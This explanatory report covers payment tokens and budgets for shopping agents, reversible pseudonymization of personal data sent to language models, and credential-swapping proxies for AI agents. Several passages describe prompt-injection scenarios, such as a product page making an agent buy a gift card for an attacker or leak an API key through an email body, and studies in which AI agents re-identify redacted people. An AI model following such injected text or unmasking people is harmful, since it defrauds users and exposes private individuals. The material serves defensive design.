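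The companies also have commercial reasons to promote these designs. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokenized versions of the cards consumers have chosen, which would preserve their rewards and preferences. This would also keep Mastercard in the transaction, whereas an agent that looked only for the cheapest way to pay might choose a bank transfer.

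### The $300 grocery budget

Tokens with a merchant, an amount and a deadline suit a single pair of shoes. They suit a standing instruction much less well. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase costs $70. With invented amounts for the rest, the month might go like this:

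| Purchase | Amount | Total for the month | Is the token valid? | Is it within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $70 | $70 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $85 | $155 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $95 | $250 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | $80 | $330 | Yes | No, it is $30 over |

The shopper didn't agree to the fourth payment, but neither the grocer nor the network can tell that from the token alone. The token is genuine, the account has money in it and the grocer has done nothing improper.

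A limit on each token doesn't solve this. If the agent uses four grocers and gives each a token capped at $300, the shopper could be charged $1,200. Tokens capped at $75 each would keep the total within the budget but block three of the four purchases above, including two the shopper had allowed.

Somebody therefore has to keep a running total of the agent's spending. The network could do it if the agent always paid with one token, and this would probably be enough for many households. It is harder if the budget covers two cards from different networks. The network would also have to handle simultaneous purchases. If $50 is left and two grocers each request $40 in the same second, each request fits the budget by itself, so the system has to reserve the first $40 before it answers the second grocer. Refunds complicate the total further, since the shopper may or may not want the agent to spend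 the returned money again.

### EMVCo's Intent Services

EMVCo announced in November 2025 that it was working on card payments by AI agents and named tokenization among the specifications it might extend (EMVCo, 2025). It published a draft framework for comment on 1 September 2026.

The draft's main proposal is a set of shared "Intent Services" that payment companies could use before, during and after a payment to register, look up and manage what a consumer has authorized. EMVCo (2026) says it concentrated on cases where an instruction has to last, such as repeat purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agents, points out in an article about the draft that the consumer may not be present when the agent pays.

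In the grocery example, the shopper might approve the $300 limit and the agent's platform would register it with the service. Each payment request would carry a reference to that record. When the fourth purchase came in for $80, the issuer would look up the record, find $50 left, and either decline the payment or ask the shopper. The draft describes the roles and data fields for such an exchange, but the details could change before EMVCo writes any specification.

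EMVCo presents the service as a complement to Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to produce cryptographic evidence of what a consumer agreed to. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co developed with Google* describes two cases. If the consumer is present, the evidence confirms that they approved the shopping cart and the payment. If the agent is acting more independently, the evidence gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. A signed instruction can prove that the consumer set a $300 limit, but it can't by itself show how much of that the agent has already spent, because the amount changes after signing.

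Comments on the framework closed on 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described it as under development. Adoption is voluntary, but EMVCo's proposals carry weight because so much of the card system relies on its specifications. EMVCo may also produce standards for identifying agents and for marking payments that involve one. Without such a marker, an issuer might not know to look for an instruction. Ant International, a payments company, is working with Visa and Mastercard on identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

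### When the payment is valid but the purchase is wrong

The shopper's limit on total spending is easier to enforce than the restriction to groceries. A card payment request normally shows the merchant and the total but not the items bought, and supermarkets also sell televisions and gift cards.

Suppose a malicious product page uses prompt injection to make the agent buy a $40 gift card from the usual supermarket and send the code to the attacker. The token is valid, and the purchase would pass both the domain check and the check against the $300 monthly budget. The issuer could catch it only if the merchant disclosed the items and the registered instruction excluded gift cards. Asking the shopper to approve every basket would help, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

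The recorded instruction may not match what the shopper wanted. A shopper might say "get the usual, and don't spend too much". If the agent's platform turns this into a $300 limit and registers it without asking the shopper, the shared record will contain the platform's guess. The shopper should therefore see and approve the exact limits on a screen that the agent can't alter.

More detailed records would improve these checks but reduce privacy. A list of what someone lets an agent buy could reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes selective disclosure, which lets each party see only the details it needs, and only when it needs them. A grocer might need proof that a purchase is within the limit without learning the limit. Privacy is harder to protect with a shared budget service than with a signed document, because whoever updates the running total learns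 at least when the agent spends and how much.

Consumers seem to distinguish between choosing a product and paying for it. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

The records could matter most in disputes. When a customer challenges a card payment today, the parties often disagree about whether the cardholder authorized it. With an agent, the customer may have authorized some purchases but not the disputed one. PYMNTS suggests that the parties would need to know what the customer told the agent, how long the permission lasted and whether the purchase stayed within it. For the fourth grocery order, a reliable record would quickly show that the agent overspent by $30, but not who should pay for the mistake. The grocer delivered the food in good faith, the issuer approved a valid token, and the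 company behind the agent may have no contract with either of them.

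## Replacing personal data in prompts and restoring it in replies

A network token limits what a shopping agent can spend, but the agent may still pass the shopper's name, home address and phone number to the company that runs the model. The shoe shop's support agent has the same problem. The shop already has to remove card numbers from customers' emails to keep the agent out of PCI DSS scope, and it can treat other personal details similarly. Software on the shop's side replaces them before the text goes to the model, then restores them in the reply. Researchers call this reversible pseudonymization. *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024), a survey, describes an early version in which a small local model cleaned the text before a larger one in the cloud received it.

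### A letter to the shoe shop

Suppose Margaret Ellison writes to the shop about a missing pair of boots, and the shop wants a language model to draft the answer. The shop's software would take these steps:

1. Detect the names, addresses and phone numbers in the letter.
2. Replace each one with a label, and record the pair in a table on the shop's own computer. "Robert Ellison" and "Robert" get the same label, so that the model can tell they are one person.
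3. Send the altered letter to the model.
4. Look for labels in the reply and put the originals back.

```
The letter
  My husband Robert Ellison's boots went to 14 Mill Lane, but we
  now live at 9 Castle Street. Please ring Robert on 07700 900142
  before Friday, when Bobs goes into hospital.
  Margaret Ellison

The altered letter
  My husband [PERSON_1]'s boots went to [ADDRESS_1], but we
  now live at [ADDRESS_2]. Please ring [PERSON_1] on [PHONE_1]
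  before Friday, when Bobs goes into hospital.
  [PERSON_2]
```

The detector missed the nickname "Bobs", so the model company receives part of a real identity next to a detail about the man's health. The draft reply has a different problem:

```
Before restoration
  Dear [PERSON_2], I'm sorry that we sent the boots to [ADDRESS_1].
  We will send a new pair to [NEW_ADDRESS] and ring [PERSON_1]
  on [PHONE_1] before Friday.

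After restoration
  Dear Margaret Ellison, I'm sorry that we sent the boots to
  14 Mill Lane. We will send a new pair to [NEW_ADDRESS] and ring
  Robert Ellison on 07700 900142 before Friday.
```

The model changed `[ADDRESS_2]` to `[NEW_ADDRESS]`, which isn't in the table. The software could guess which address belongs there, but a wrong guess would send the second pair to the old house too. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a cautious restoration program that leaves rewritten and invented labels as they are. Payment software rarely has this problem because it copies tokens exactly, whereas a language model writes its reply from scratch and may change the labels.

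Presidio, a free toolkit originally developed at Microsoft, can detect the personal data. It combines search patterns, which suit phone and card numbers, with language software trained to recognize names. Each match gets a confidence score, and the developer sets the minimum score to accept. Another free tool, Prompt Anonymizer, builds on Presidio and adds the table and the restoration step.

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how well labels survive. Two fairly small models wrote 760 summaries and replies from synthetic UK documents. They altered 65 labels, for example by dropping a bracket, but a restoration program that tolerated such changes recovered every one. One of the models also produced 21 labels that the software had never issued. Russian was harder because names change their endings with the grammar of the sentence,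 and about one name in twenty came back in the wrong form.

### Labels, realistic substitutes and encrypted values

A payment processor uses a token only to find the account, so the token can be meaningless as long as old software accepts its format. An API key can also be replaced with a meaningless token, because the model never has to reason about the key. But a model often has to reason about personal data. If a customer asks whether she can still return a pair of boots within 30 days, the model has to calculate the time between two dates, which it can't do if it sees only `[DATE_1]` and `[DATE_2]`.

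The shop could use realistic substitutes instead of labels, so that Robert Ellison becomes Peter Hammond and 9 Castle Street becomes 22 Orchard Road. The letter then reads naturally, and a real name left in by mistake is harder to spot among the invented ones. With labels, anyone who reads the altered letter can see that "Bobs" is real. But realistic substitutes make a failed restoration more dangerous. An employee would notice `[NEW_ADDRESS]` in a draft, but might well post the boots to 22 Orchard Road. Merchants face much the same choice when deciding whether to use tokens that look like card numbers.

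A third option is format-preserving encryption, which needs a key instead of a table. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses it for names, card numbers and phone numbers, which it treats as values where only the format matters to the answer. It adds random noise to values such as salaries and ages, because the answer may depend on their approximate size, which encryption would hide.

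If the true age is x, Preempt sends the age i with a probability proportional to

```
e^(-ε|x - i| / 2)
```

where ε is a privacy setting, and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε set to 1, each further year of error is about 39% less likely than the year before. A customer aged 46 would appear as 46 about a quarter of the time, and as someone between 41 and 51 about 94% of the time. If the prompt contains several such numbers, Preempt divides ε among them, so each gets noisier. It also can't remove the noise from the reply, so the model's advice will be about a slightly different person.

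Noise can also make related numbers inconsistent. If a prompt gives a monthly salary of $1,000 and an annual salary of $12,000, adding separate noise to each would break the 12-to-1 ratio. Preempt can change the monthly figure and multiply the result by 12, but only if someone has specified how the two are related.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used 31 questions about facts in a document to test whether the format of substitute values matters. GPT-4 answered all 31 correctly when Preempt encrypted the values but kept their format. It answered 22 correctly when ordinary encryption turned the values into random strings, and 24 when the substitutes had the wrong format, such as a four-digit ZIP code. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that a model handles familiar-looking values more reliably, even when it only has to find and repeat them.

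Only 73,049 of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings are valid dates between 1900 and 2099, so encrypting a date's digits almost never produces one. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) avoids this by numbering the valid dates, encrypting the number and converting the result back into a date. Each date is then plausible, but the relation between dates is lost. In 97 documents with two dates each, the dates stayed in the right order only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

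Moving every date in a document by the same number of days preserves their order and the gaps between them, which is enough for Margaret's 30-day question. But it can move last month's purchase into the future. In the same test, the model used past and future correctly in only 5% of documents, compared with 73% for the original text. Moving the current date stated in the prompt by the same amount raised the figure to 77%.

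### The cost in answer quality

Replacing names has little effect on translation quality, because translating a sentence about Robert Ellison requires no information about him. With Preempt, GPT-4o's score for translating sentences with names into German, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 0.287 to 0.278.

Replacing personal data with labels lowers scores far more on some tasks than on others. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests, once in their original form and once with labels replacing names, places and amounts. They restored the originals in the answers before marking them. Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o mini's score on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, fell from 0.80 to 0.32.

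The number of labels doesn't explain the collapse. RGB questions averaged 79 replaced mentions and questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, averaged 67, but GPT-4o mini's MuSR score stayed at about 0.70. A model can probably solve a MuSR problem by keeping track of who did what, even if labels replace the names. Replacing every hidden value with the same "redacted" mark makes this impossible, and it cut the MuSR score to 0.52. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no clear difference.

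Some of the damage came from hiding things that were never private. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another, the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, but the software hid both rates and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may handle labels better, but no model can compare two numbers it hasn't received. A shop would do better to replace only what identifies a customer and leave order dates, prices and shoe sizes unchanged, though those details can also help to identify someone.

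### What detectors miss

Everything described so far depends on the software finding the personal data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found about 96% of the distinct sensitive values in short sentences for translation, and 92% of the characters in longer summaries of books and films. The more values a document contains, the more likely the software is to miss at least one. A detector that finds 99% of values will miss at least one in about 23% of documents that contain 26 values.

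Beskorovainyi tested several free tools on 1,000 synthetic UK contracts, letters, personnel records and medical summaries, with an average of about 26 values in each:

| Tool | ID, bank and card numbers found | Names, addresses and organisations found | Documents with a whole value still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| GLiNER Guard | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | 95.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
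| pii-roundtrip | 100% | 99.98% | 0.2% |

Presidio looks better than it should in the last column, because an address counts there only if all of it stayed visible. On a stricter count, Presidio left at least part of some value visible in every document. OpenAI's tool looks worse than it should because the column includes organisations, which the tool isn't designed to find. Without them, its figure drops to 33%.

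About four in ten documents were deliberately untidy, with features such as typing errors or numbers written out in words. Presidio left a whole value visible in 89% of these and 41% of the others. GLiNER Guard sometimes hid a person's full name at the top of a letter but missed a shorter form in the signature, much as the shop's detector missed "Bobs".

The last tool in the table, pii-roundtrip, is Beskorovainyi's own. It builds on GLiNER Guard and hides every later mention of a name it has found, a sensible remedy for missed signatures. But Beskorovainyi developed it with documents from the same generator that produced the test set, while the other tools ran with their documented settings. The 0.2% is therefore probably optimistic for real letters.

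Results can vary greatly from one collection of text to another. Veil-Then-Reveal left 2.9% of personal values exposed in 1,000 documents from the ai4privacy collection, but 27% in 664 chatbot requests from the PUPA collection. Some rival methods exposed much less on PUPA by rewriting the request. One exposed only 0.2% of the values, but it kept just 13% of the wording, and its changes could not be reversed. A company relying on any of these tools should measure how many personal values the tool misses in a sample of the company's own letters.

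### Identifying people from what is left

Even if the software had caught "Bobs", the letter would still describe a married man who recently moved house and bought boots, and who goes into hospital on Friday. A neighbour might be able to name him from that, though a stranger probably couldn't. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not aim to prevent this sort of inference with Preempt.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk with profiles based on US census data, choosing people whose details made them easy to single out. GPT-4.1 wrote transcripts around the profiles, each tool cleaned the transcripts, and GPT-4.1 then tried to infer the missing details. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

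After Presidio cleaned the text, the model could still identify 41% of people whose details appeared in standard form and 77% of those whose details appeared in unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting. When the text only hinted at the details, Presidio made almost no difference, lowering the share of people identified from 32% to 30%. The share of details a tool finds is therefore a poor guide to safety. For example, a tool that hides someone's sex and marital status but misses their date of birth finds two of the three details but leaves the most revealing one.

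The study also tested a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites the text while another tries to identify the person. Given the exact list of details to hide, the method cut identification of people whose details were plainly stated to 2%, but in practice nobody knows in advance which details will identify a person. With Presidio's standard list, the figure was 56%.

Web search makes it easier to identify people from such clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of the users and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. These users had never tried to hide their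 identities, so they were easier targets than most. But the agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted before publication.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so every answer could be checked. The researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts whose subjects models had already identified. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better than masking, halving the average success rate, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. This favours realistic substitutes over labels, but it meant falsifying facts about people's lives that a model may need when answering a customer.

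Wen and Li also instructed the models to respect privacy. Correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search. Someone who wants to identify a customer can leave the instruction out.

A short letter about boots contains far fewer clues than an interview or years of forum posts. The risk grows if the shop sends the model a customer's whole correspondence or uses the same substitute for that customer every time. Veil-Then-Reveal changes its substitutes for each session, so the model company can't easily link one conversation to the next. Single-use payment tokens have the same advantage over multi-use ones.

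### Is the altered letter still personal data?

Article 4(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines pseudonymization. According to ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, the definition means that nobody should be able to link the data to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. In the shoe shop's case, this is the table of labels.

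The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, adopted a consultation version of its guidelines on pseudonymization in January 2025. In its announcement, the EDPB (2025) calls pseudonymization a safeguard that may help organisations meet their duties, though it does not release them from those duties. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the guidelines treat data as personal if someone could link it back to an individual using additional information. According to Hunton's *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025), a final version was expected later that year.

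The EU's Court of Justice took a more conditional view in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in the collapse of Banco Popular. The SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then shared the data with its contractor Deloitte, which it had not named as a recipient, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

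The Court held that pseudonymized data may be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* describes the test as depending on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes two other findings that went against the SRB. The comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, and the duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depends on the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the key terms identically.

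If Margaret lives in the EU, her letter is still personal data for the shop because the shop can reverse every label. The shop should also tell customers that it shares their data with the model company, even if that company can't identify anyone.

Whether the altered letter is personal data for the model company is less certain. The letter almost certainly is if the software misses a full name and address. If the software misses nothing, the company could argue that it has no reasonable way to identify Margaret. That argument is weaker for a long and distinctive document, now that an AI agent can search for its subject for a few dollars. Deleting the table after each reply would protect the shop against its later theft, but wouldn't change the shop's own duties while it still has the original letter.

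## Proxies that swap credentials for AI agents

Hiding an API key from a language model is simpler than hiding a customer's address because a meaningless placeholder can replace the key. For example, a shoe shop's support agent can use a placeholder to look up a payment at Stripe if a proxy substitutes the real key before the request reaches Stripe. Fly.io released such a proxy, Tokenizer, in July 2023. The company named it after payment tokenization but built it for an ordinary web application, before most developers were working with AI agents.

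### How Tokenizer works

Fly.io's main application had collected secrets for several other companies' services, and its engineers trusted that application less than any other part of their system. They decided to only remove secrets from it, never add any. *Tokenized Tokens*, by Ben Toews, explains why the usual methods fell short. A secrets manager, which stores secrets and releases them to approved programs, can log every request, but an intruder in the application can make the same requests. A separate small program for each service would keep the secrets out of the application, but Fly.io would have had to write all of those programs.

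Tokenizer does the work of all those small programs. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Fly.io encrypts each new secret with Tokenizer's public key and lets the application store the encrypted secret. The application can't decrypt the secret because only Tokenizer has the private key.

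The sealed package contains rules as well as the secret. Here is an example adapted from the project's guide, *Tokenizer*:

```
Inside the sealed package
   credential:      my-stripe-api-token
   who may use it:  a caller whose password matches this hash
   where:           api.stripe.com

The application sends to Tokenizer
   GET http://api.stripe.com/
   Proxy-Tokenizer:      (the sealed package)
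   Proxy-Authorization:  Bearer trustno1

Stripe receives
   GET /
   Authorization:  Bearer my-stripe-api-token
```

Tokenizer decrypts the package, checks the password "trustno1" against the hash and compares the destination with the list of permitted hosts. If both match, it adds the key to the request and forwards it over an encrypted connection. A thief who copies only the encrypted package can't use it without the password.

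The host list protects against an intruder who has both. Without it, the intruder could send the package through Tokenizer to an echo server and read the key in the reply. The version that pkg.go.dev (2023) documents already had the list, but it is optional, and the first example in the guide leaves it out. A developer who copied that example would hide the key from the application, but an intruder in the application could still obtain it.

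Tokenizer has no vault, so it is closer to vaultless tokenization than to VGS's service. Fly.io can run many copies of it without keeping them synchronized. But as with format-preserving encryption, a thief with the database and Tokenizer's private key could recover every secret. Because the rules are sealed with the secret, an intruder in the application can't add a host, but Fly.io also has to seal the original secret again to remove one. Even then, the old package keeps working until somebody revokes the Stripe key or replaces Tokenizer's key pair.

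Later versions of Tokenizer can also seal credentials that arrive in replies. Google, for example, issues short-lived OAuth access tokens to programs that prove their identity with a private key. Tokenizer provides this proof, receives the access token and gives the application only a sealed copy that lasts 59 minutes. It therefore does what VGS calls revealing on the way out and redacting on the way back.

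### How SSOkenizer takes in credentials

Fly.io also wanted customers to log in with their Google accounts. In the normal process, Google would give an OAuth access token to the application, which would hold the real credential briefly before sealing it. SSOkenizer, a second small program, removes that gap. According to pkg.go.dev's *ssokenizer* (2024), it works like this:

1. The application sends the user's browser to SSOkenizer with a random value that it has linked to the user's session.
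2. The user logs in at Google and approves the connection.
3. SSOkenizer obtains the OAuth access token from Google and seals it with Tokenizer's public key.
4. SSOkenizer sends the browser back to the application with the sealed package, its expiry time and the random value.
5. The application checks that the random value is the one it issued, so that an attacker can't slip a different login into the user's session.

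When the OAuth access token expires, the application asks SSOkenizer for another through Tokenizer and again receives only a sealed copy.

SSOkenizer does the same job as a hosted payment field but protects better against skimmers. Users never type an OAuth access token, so a skimmer on the application's page can't use a fake field to capture one. A fake Google page could still collect the user's password.

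### Tools built for agents

Fly.io extended the idea to language models in April 2025. *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* describes a user who wants a model to sort their email but doesn't want to give it lasting access to the account. The model could hold a placeholder, and a separate machine with no model on it could replace the placeholder with the real OAuth access token.

Several companies released tools that swap credentials for AI agents in 2026. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, launched Deno Sandbox in February. Its customers were building services that immediately run code written by a language model, without human review, and that code often needs API keys. Deno runs the code in a small virtual machine that holds a placeholder in place of each key. The developer lists the permitted hosts for each key, and a proxy outside the machine inserts the key only in requests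 to those hosts. According to Deno's *Security*, the code can still connect to any other site unless the developer separately restricts its network access.

*Agent Vault* describes an open-source tool released in April by Infisical, which already stored secrets for ordinary software. An administrator puts credentials in a vault and defines services, each pairing a host with a credential and a login method. An agent can't add credentials or services by itself, but it can propose them, and a person then approves the proposal and supplies the key.

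By July, Infisical had concluded that its earlier tool combined two separate jobs, storing secrets and inserting them. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes a commercial successor that fetches secrets from Infisical's main product and stores none itself. Varlock, another secrets manager, similarly separated the two jobs and lets developers keep their keys in any supported store they already use.

### A request to Stripe

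Varlock's *Credential proxy* gives an example with Stripe that suits the shoe shop's support agent. The developer writes three lines in a settings file:

```
# @proxy(domain="api.stripe.com")
# @placeholder=sk_test_00000000000000000000000000
STRIPE_SECRET_KEY=yourPreferredPlugin()
```

The first line names the only host that may receive the key. The second sets the placeholder, and the third tells Varlock where to fetch the real key. The developer then starts the agent through Varlock. Suppose a customer asks whether a £60 payment went through:

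1. The agent's software reads `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` and gets the placeholder.
2. It writes a normal request to Stripe with the placeholder in the Authorization header.
3. A network setting directs the request to Varlock's proxy on the same computer.
4. The proxy finds the rule for api.stripe.com and checks that it has really connected to Stripe.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key, forwards the request and records it in a log.
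6. Stripe's answer comes back through the proxy to the agent.

```
The agent sends
   GET https://api.stripe.com/v1/charges/ch_1042
   Authorization: Bearer sk_test_00000000000000000000000000

Stripe receives
   GET https://api.stripe.com/v1/charges/ch_1042
   Authorization: Bearer (the real key)
```

Varlock's proxy reads the encrypted request by presenting a certificate in Stripe's name, which Varlock has set the agent's software to trust. Tokenizer instead accepts unencrypted requests over a private network. Varlock also changes the real key back to the placeholder in replies, but it skips compressed or large replies and misses altered copies of the key. Simple replacement fails if the agent's software encodes the key or signs the request with it, so Varlock and Tokenizer can do some of the encoding and signing themselves.

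Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* reports a test of the same kind of swap. Infisical told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to send the placeholder "demo token" to Postman Echo, a public server that returns whatever it receives. The reply contained "demo token" without the proxy, and the real credential from the vault with it.

The test proves that the swap happened outside Claude Code. Infisical also presents it as proof that Claude only ever held the placeholder, even though the reply returned the real credential to the agent. The same leak occurred in VGS's test, and it is the reason to permit only hosts that don't repeat the credentials they receive.

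### Where in the request the key may go

A host rule doesn't prevent an attacker from putting the placeholder in the wrong part of a permitted request. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* gives the example of an email service. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write an email with the placeholder in its text. If the proxy replaced the placeholder everywhere, the email service would deliver the real key to the attacker. Basis Theory's markers carry the same risk for card numbers.

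Agents can also cause this leak without an attacker. They often quote their settings in a conversation, and their software sends the conversation to the model company with each request. If the hidden key is the API key for the model, a proxy that replaced placeholders throughout the request would also replace any placeholder quoted there, putting the real key in the model's context window.

By default, Varlock therefore replaces placeholders only in request headers, and excludes several headers that services commonly log or pass on. It leaves any placeholder in the body unchanged and records that it was there. If a service needs the key in the body, the developer has to name the exact field, much as a merchant does in a VGS route. Developers can use a broader setting for bodies that Varlock can't divide into fields, but that setting brings the risk back.

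Rules can also block particular actions. The shop could let the agent look up payments but not create refunds, by forbidding the path `/v1/refunds/**` for the type of request that creates them. An attacker might disguise the path as `/v1/charges/../refunds/x` or `/v1/%72efunds/x`, both of which resolve to `/v1/refunds/x`. Varlock converts such paths to their standard form before it applies the rule.

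### What placeholders look like

Most placeholders make no attempt to resemble a key:

| Tool | What the agent holds | Resembles a real key? |
|---|---|---|
| Deno Sandbox | `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_b14043a2…` | No |
| Agent Vault | `__GITHUB_TOKEN__`, or nothing | No |
| Varlock, by default | `vlk_placeholder_…` | No |
| Varlock, set by the developer | `sk_test_0000…` | Yes |
| Tokenizer | A sealed package | No |

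Like a card token that passes the Luhn check, a placeholder that looks like a real key can get through software that checks the format. Client libraries from Stripe or OpenAI may check that a key starts with `sk_` or `sk-` before sending anything, and would reject Varlock's default placeholder. Programs that don't check the format accept any placeholder. Varlock warns developers when it has to use the default for a key that the proxy will insert.

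Making a substitute that works with old software and is also easy to recognize is much simpler for API keys than it was for card numbers. An API key is long and can contain letters, so a developer can keep the prefix and fill the rest with zeros that any colleague would notice. An automatic scanner for leaked keys might still flag the placeholder. The agent probably needs a few dozen placeholders at most, and they only have to differ from one another.

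A placeholder can be easy to guess because it does nothing without access to the proxy. Infisical describes `__GITHUB_TOKEN__` as safe to store in plain text. With Agent Vault, the agent uses its own credential to access the proxy, just as a merchant's server uses a username and password for VGS. An administrator can cut the agent off by revoking that one credential, without changing the keys for GitHub or Stripe.

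Some proxies work without placeholders. In *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs*, Cardwell describes a homemade proxy that adds a GitHub key to any suitable request, so the agent can omit the header that carries the key. Stripe's card forwarding service works similarly when it fills in blank card fields. Cardwell needed a placeholder only for a home automation system that expects the key inside a message instead of a header.

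### The parts side by side

Nearly every part of a payment proxy has a counterpart in these tools:

| Card payments | Agent tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Placeholder | `sk_test_0000…` |
| Vault | Secret store | A vault in Agent Vault |
| Vaultless token | Sealed package | Tokenizer |
| Outbound route | Host rule | `domain="api.stripe.com"` in Varlock |
| Field path in a route | Rule on where the key may go | Varlock's headers-only default |
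| Card-like format | Key-like format | The prefix `sk_` |
| Hosted field | Separate intake for credentials | SSOkenizer |
| Merchant's login for the proxy | Agent's login for the proxy | Agent Vault's agent credential |

The secret store is as attractive to thieves as a card vault, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed.

Network tokens also have a counterpart, in which the agent holds a real, short-lived credential instead of a placeholder that a proxy swaps. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a credential that lasts seconds or minutes and covers only the task at hand. The agent also signs each request with a temporary private key, so a thief needs both the key and the credential, much as a phone wallet's token needs a cryptogram. Hartman prefers this to a proxy where the outside service supports it, because a proxy slows every request and can stop all of them if it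 fails. For services that accept only long-lived keys, Hartman proposes a proxy.

### Borrowed or reinvented?

A few of these proxies have a documented link to payment tokenization. VGS reused its payment technology directly, extending its card proxy to API keys by 2022. Fly.io acknowledged the resemblance in the name of its proxy, Tokenizer. *Credential Tokenization*, from the identity security company SlashID, credits both Fly.io and payment processors. SlashID's version is closer to a card vault than Tokenizer is, because the application sends only an identifier and the proxy fetches the secret from a separate store.

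The makers of the newer agent tools name other precedents. Deno compares its proxy to httpjail, which restricts a program's web requests. Varlock cites the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and Anthropic's design for hosted agents. Infisical cites Anthropic, Browser Use, Vercel and Cloudflare, and compares Agent Vault to mitmproxy, which developers use to inspect web traffic. Hartman draws on cloud access security brokers, which companies place between their employees and online services. None of them mentions card payments in these accounts. Cardwell, who built on mitmproxy, says only that others had the idea first.

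Launch announcements are unreliable records of where a design came from, and some of these engineers may well have known about payment proxies. But most software can already send its requests through a proxy and read its keys from settings, so once developers wanted an agent to use a key without reading it, several could easily have arrived at the same design. Parallel invention therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the 2026 tools.

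On 3 February 2026, soon after Deno's launch, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described Deno's placeholders and noted that a reader had pointed out elsewhere that Tokenizer used the same pattern. A Fly.io customer read this and asked on the company's forum, in *Sprites + Tokenizer*, how to put Tokenizer between Claude Code and the services it used. The customer was running the agent in one of Fly.io's sandboxes, which appeared to have no private connection to a Tokenizer server.

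## How far the comparison between card numbers and agent credentials holds

Credential proxies resemble payment proxies so closely that it is tempting to expect the same protection from both. Tokens made a stolen order database almost useless to thieves, so placeholders should make a hijacked agent almost harmless. That argument relies on seven premises, all of them at least roughly true of cards:

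1. The holder of the stand-in never needs the real value.
2. A stolen stand-in is worthless.
3. The holder is ordinary software, which doesn't act on text written by strangers.
4. The hidden value permits one bounded act, such as a £60 payment.
5. Somebody can detect misuse and reverse it.
6. An outside body checks the vault.
7. The companies that accept the hidden value help to protect it.

Suppose the shoe shop keeps its software on GitHub, and its developer uses a coding agent. The shop has two repositories, each holding a project's files and their history. The public one contains a shoe-size calculator that other shops may copy, and the private one contains the code for the shop's website, including the checkout page. The agent holds the placeholder `__GITHUB_TOKEN__`. A credential proxy replaces it with the real key, a GitHub personal access token, but only in requests to api.github.com.

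### Does the agent ever need the key?

A merchant doesn't need the card number for most purposes. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, a merchant can handle refunds, loyalty schemes and chargebacks, in which a customer's bank reverses a disputed payment, with only a token. An agent has even less use for the characters in an API key.

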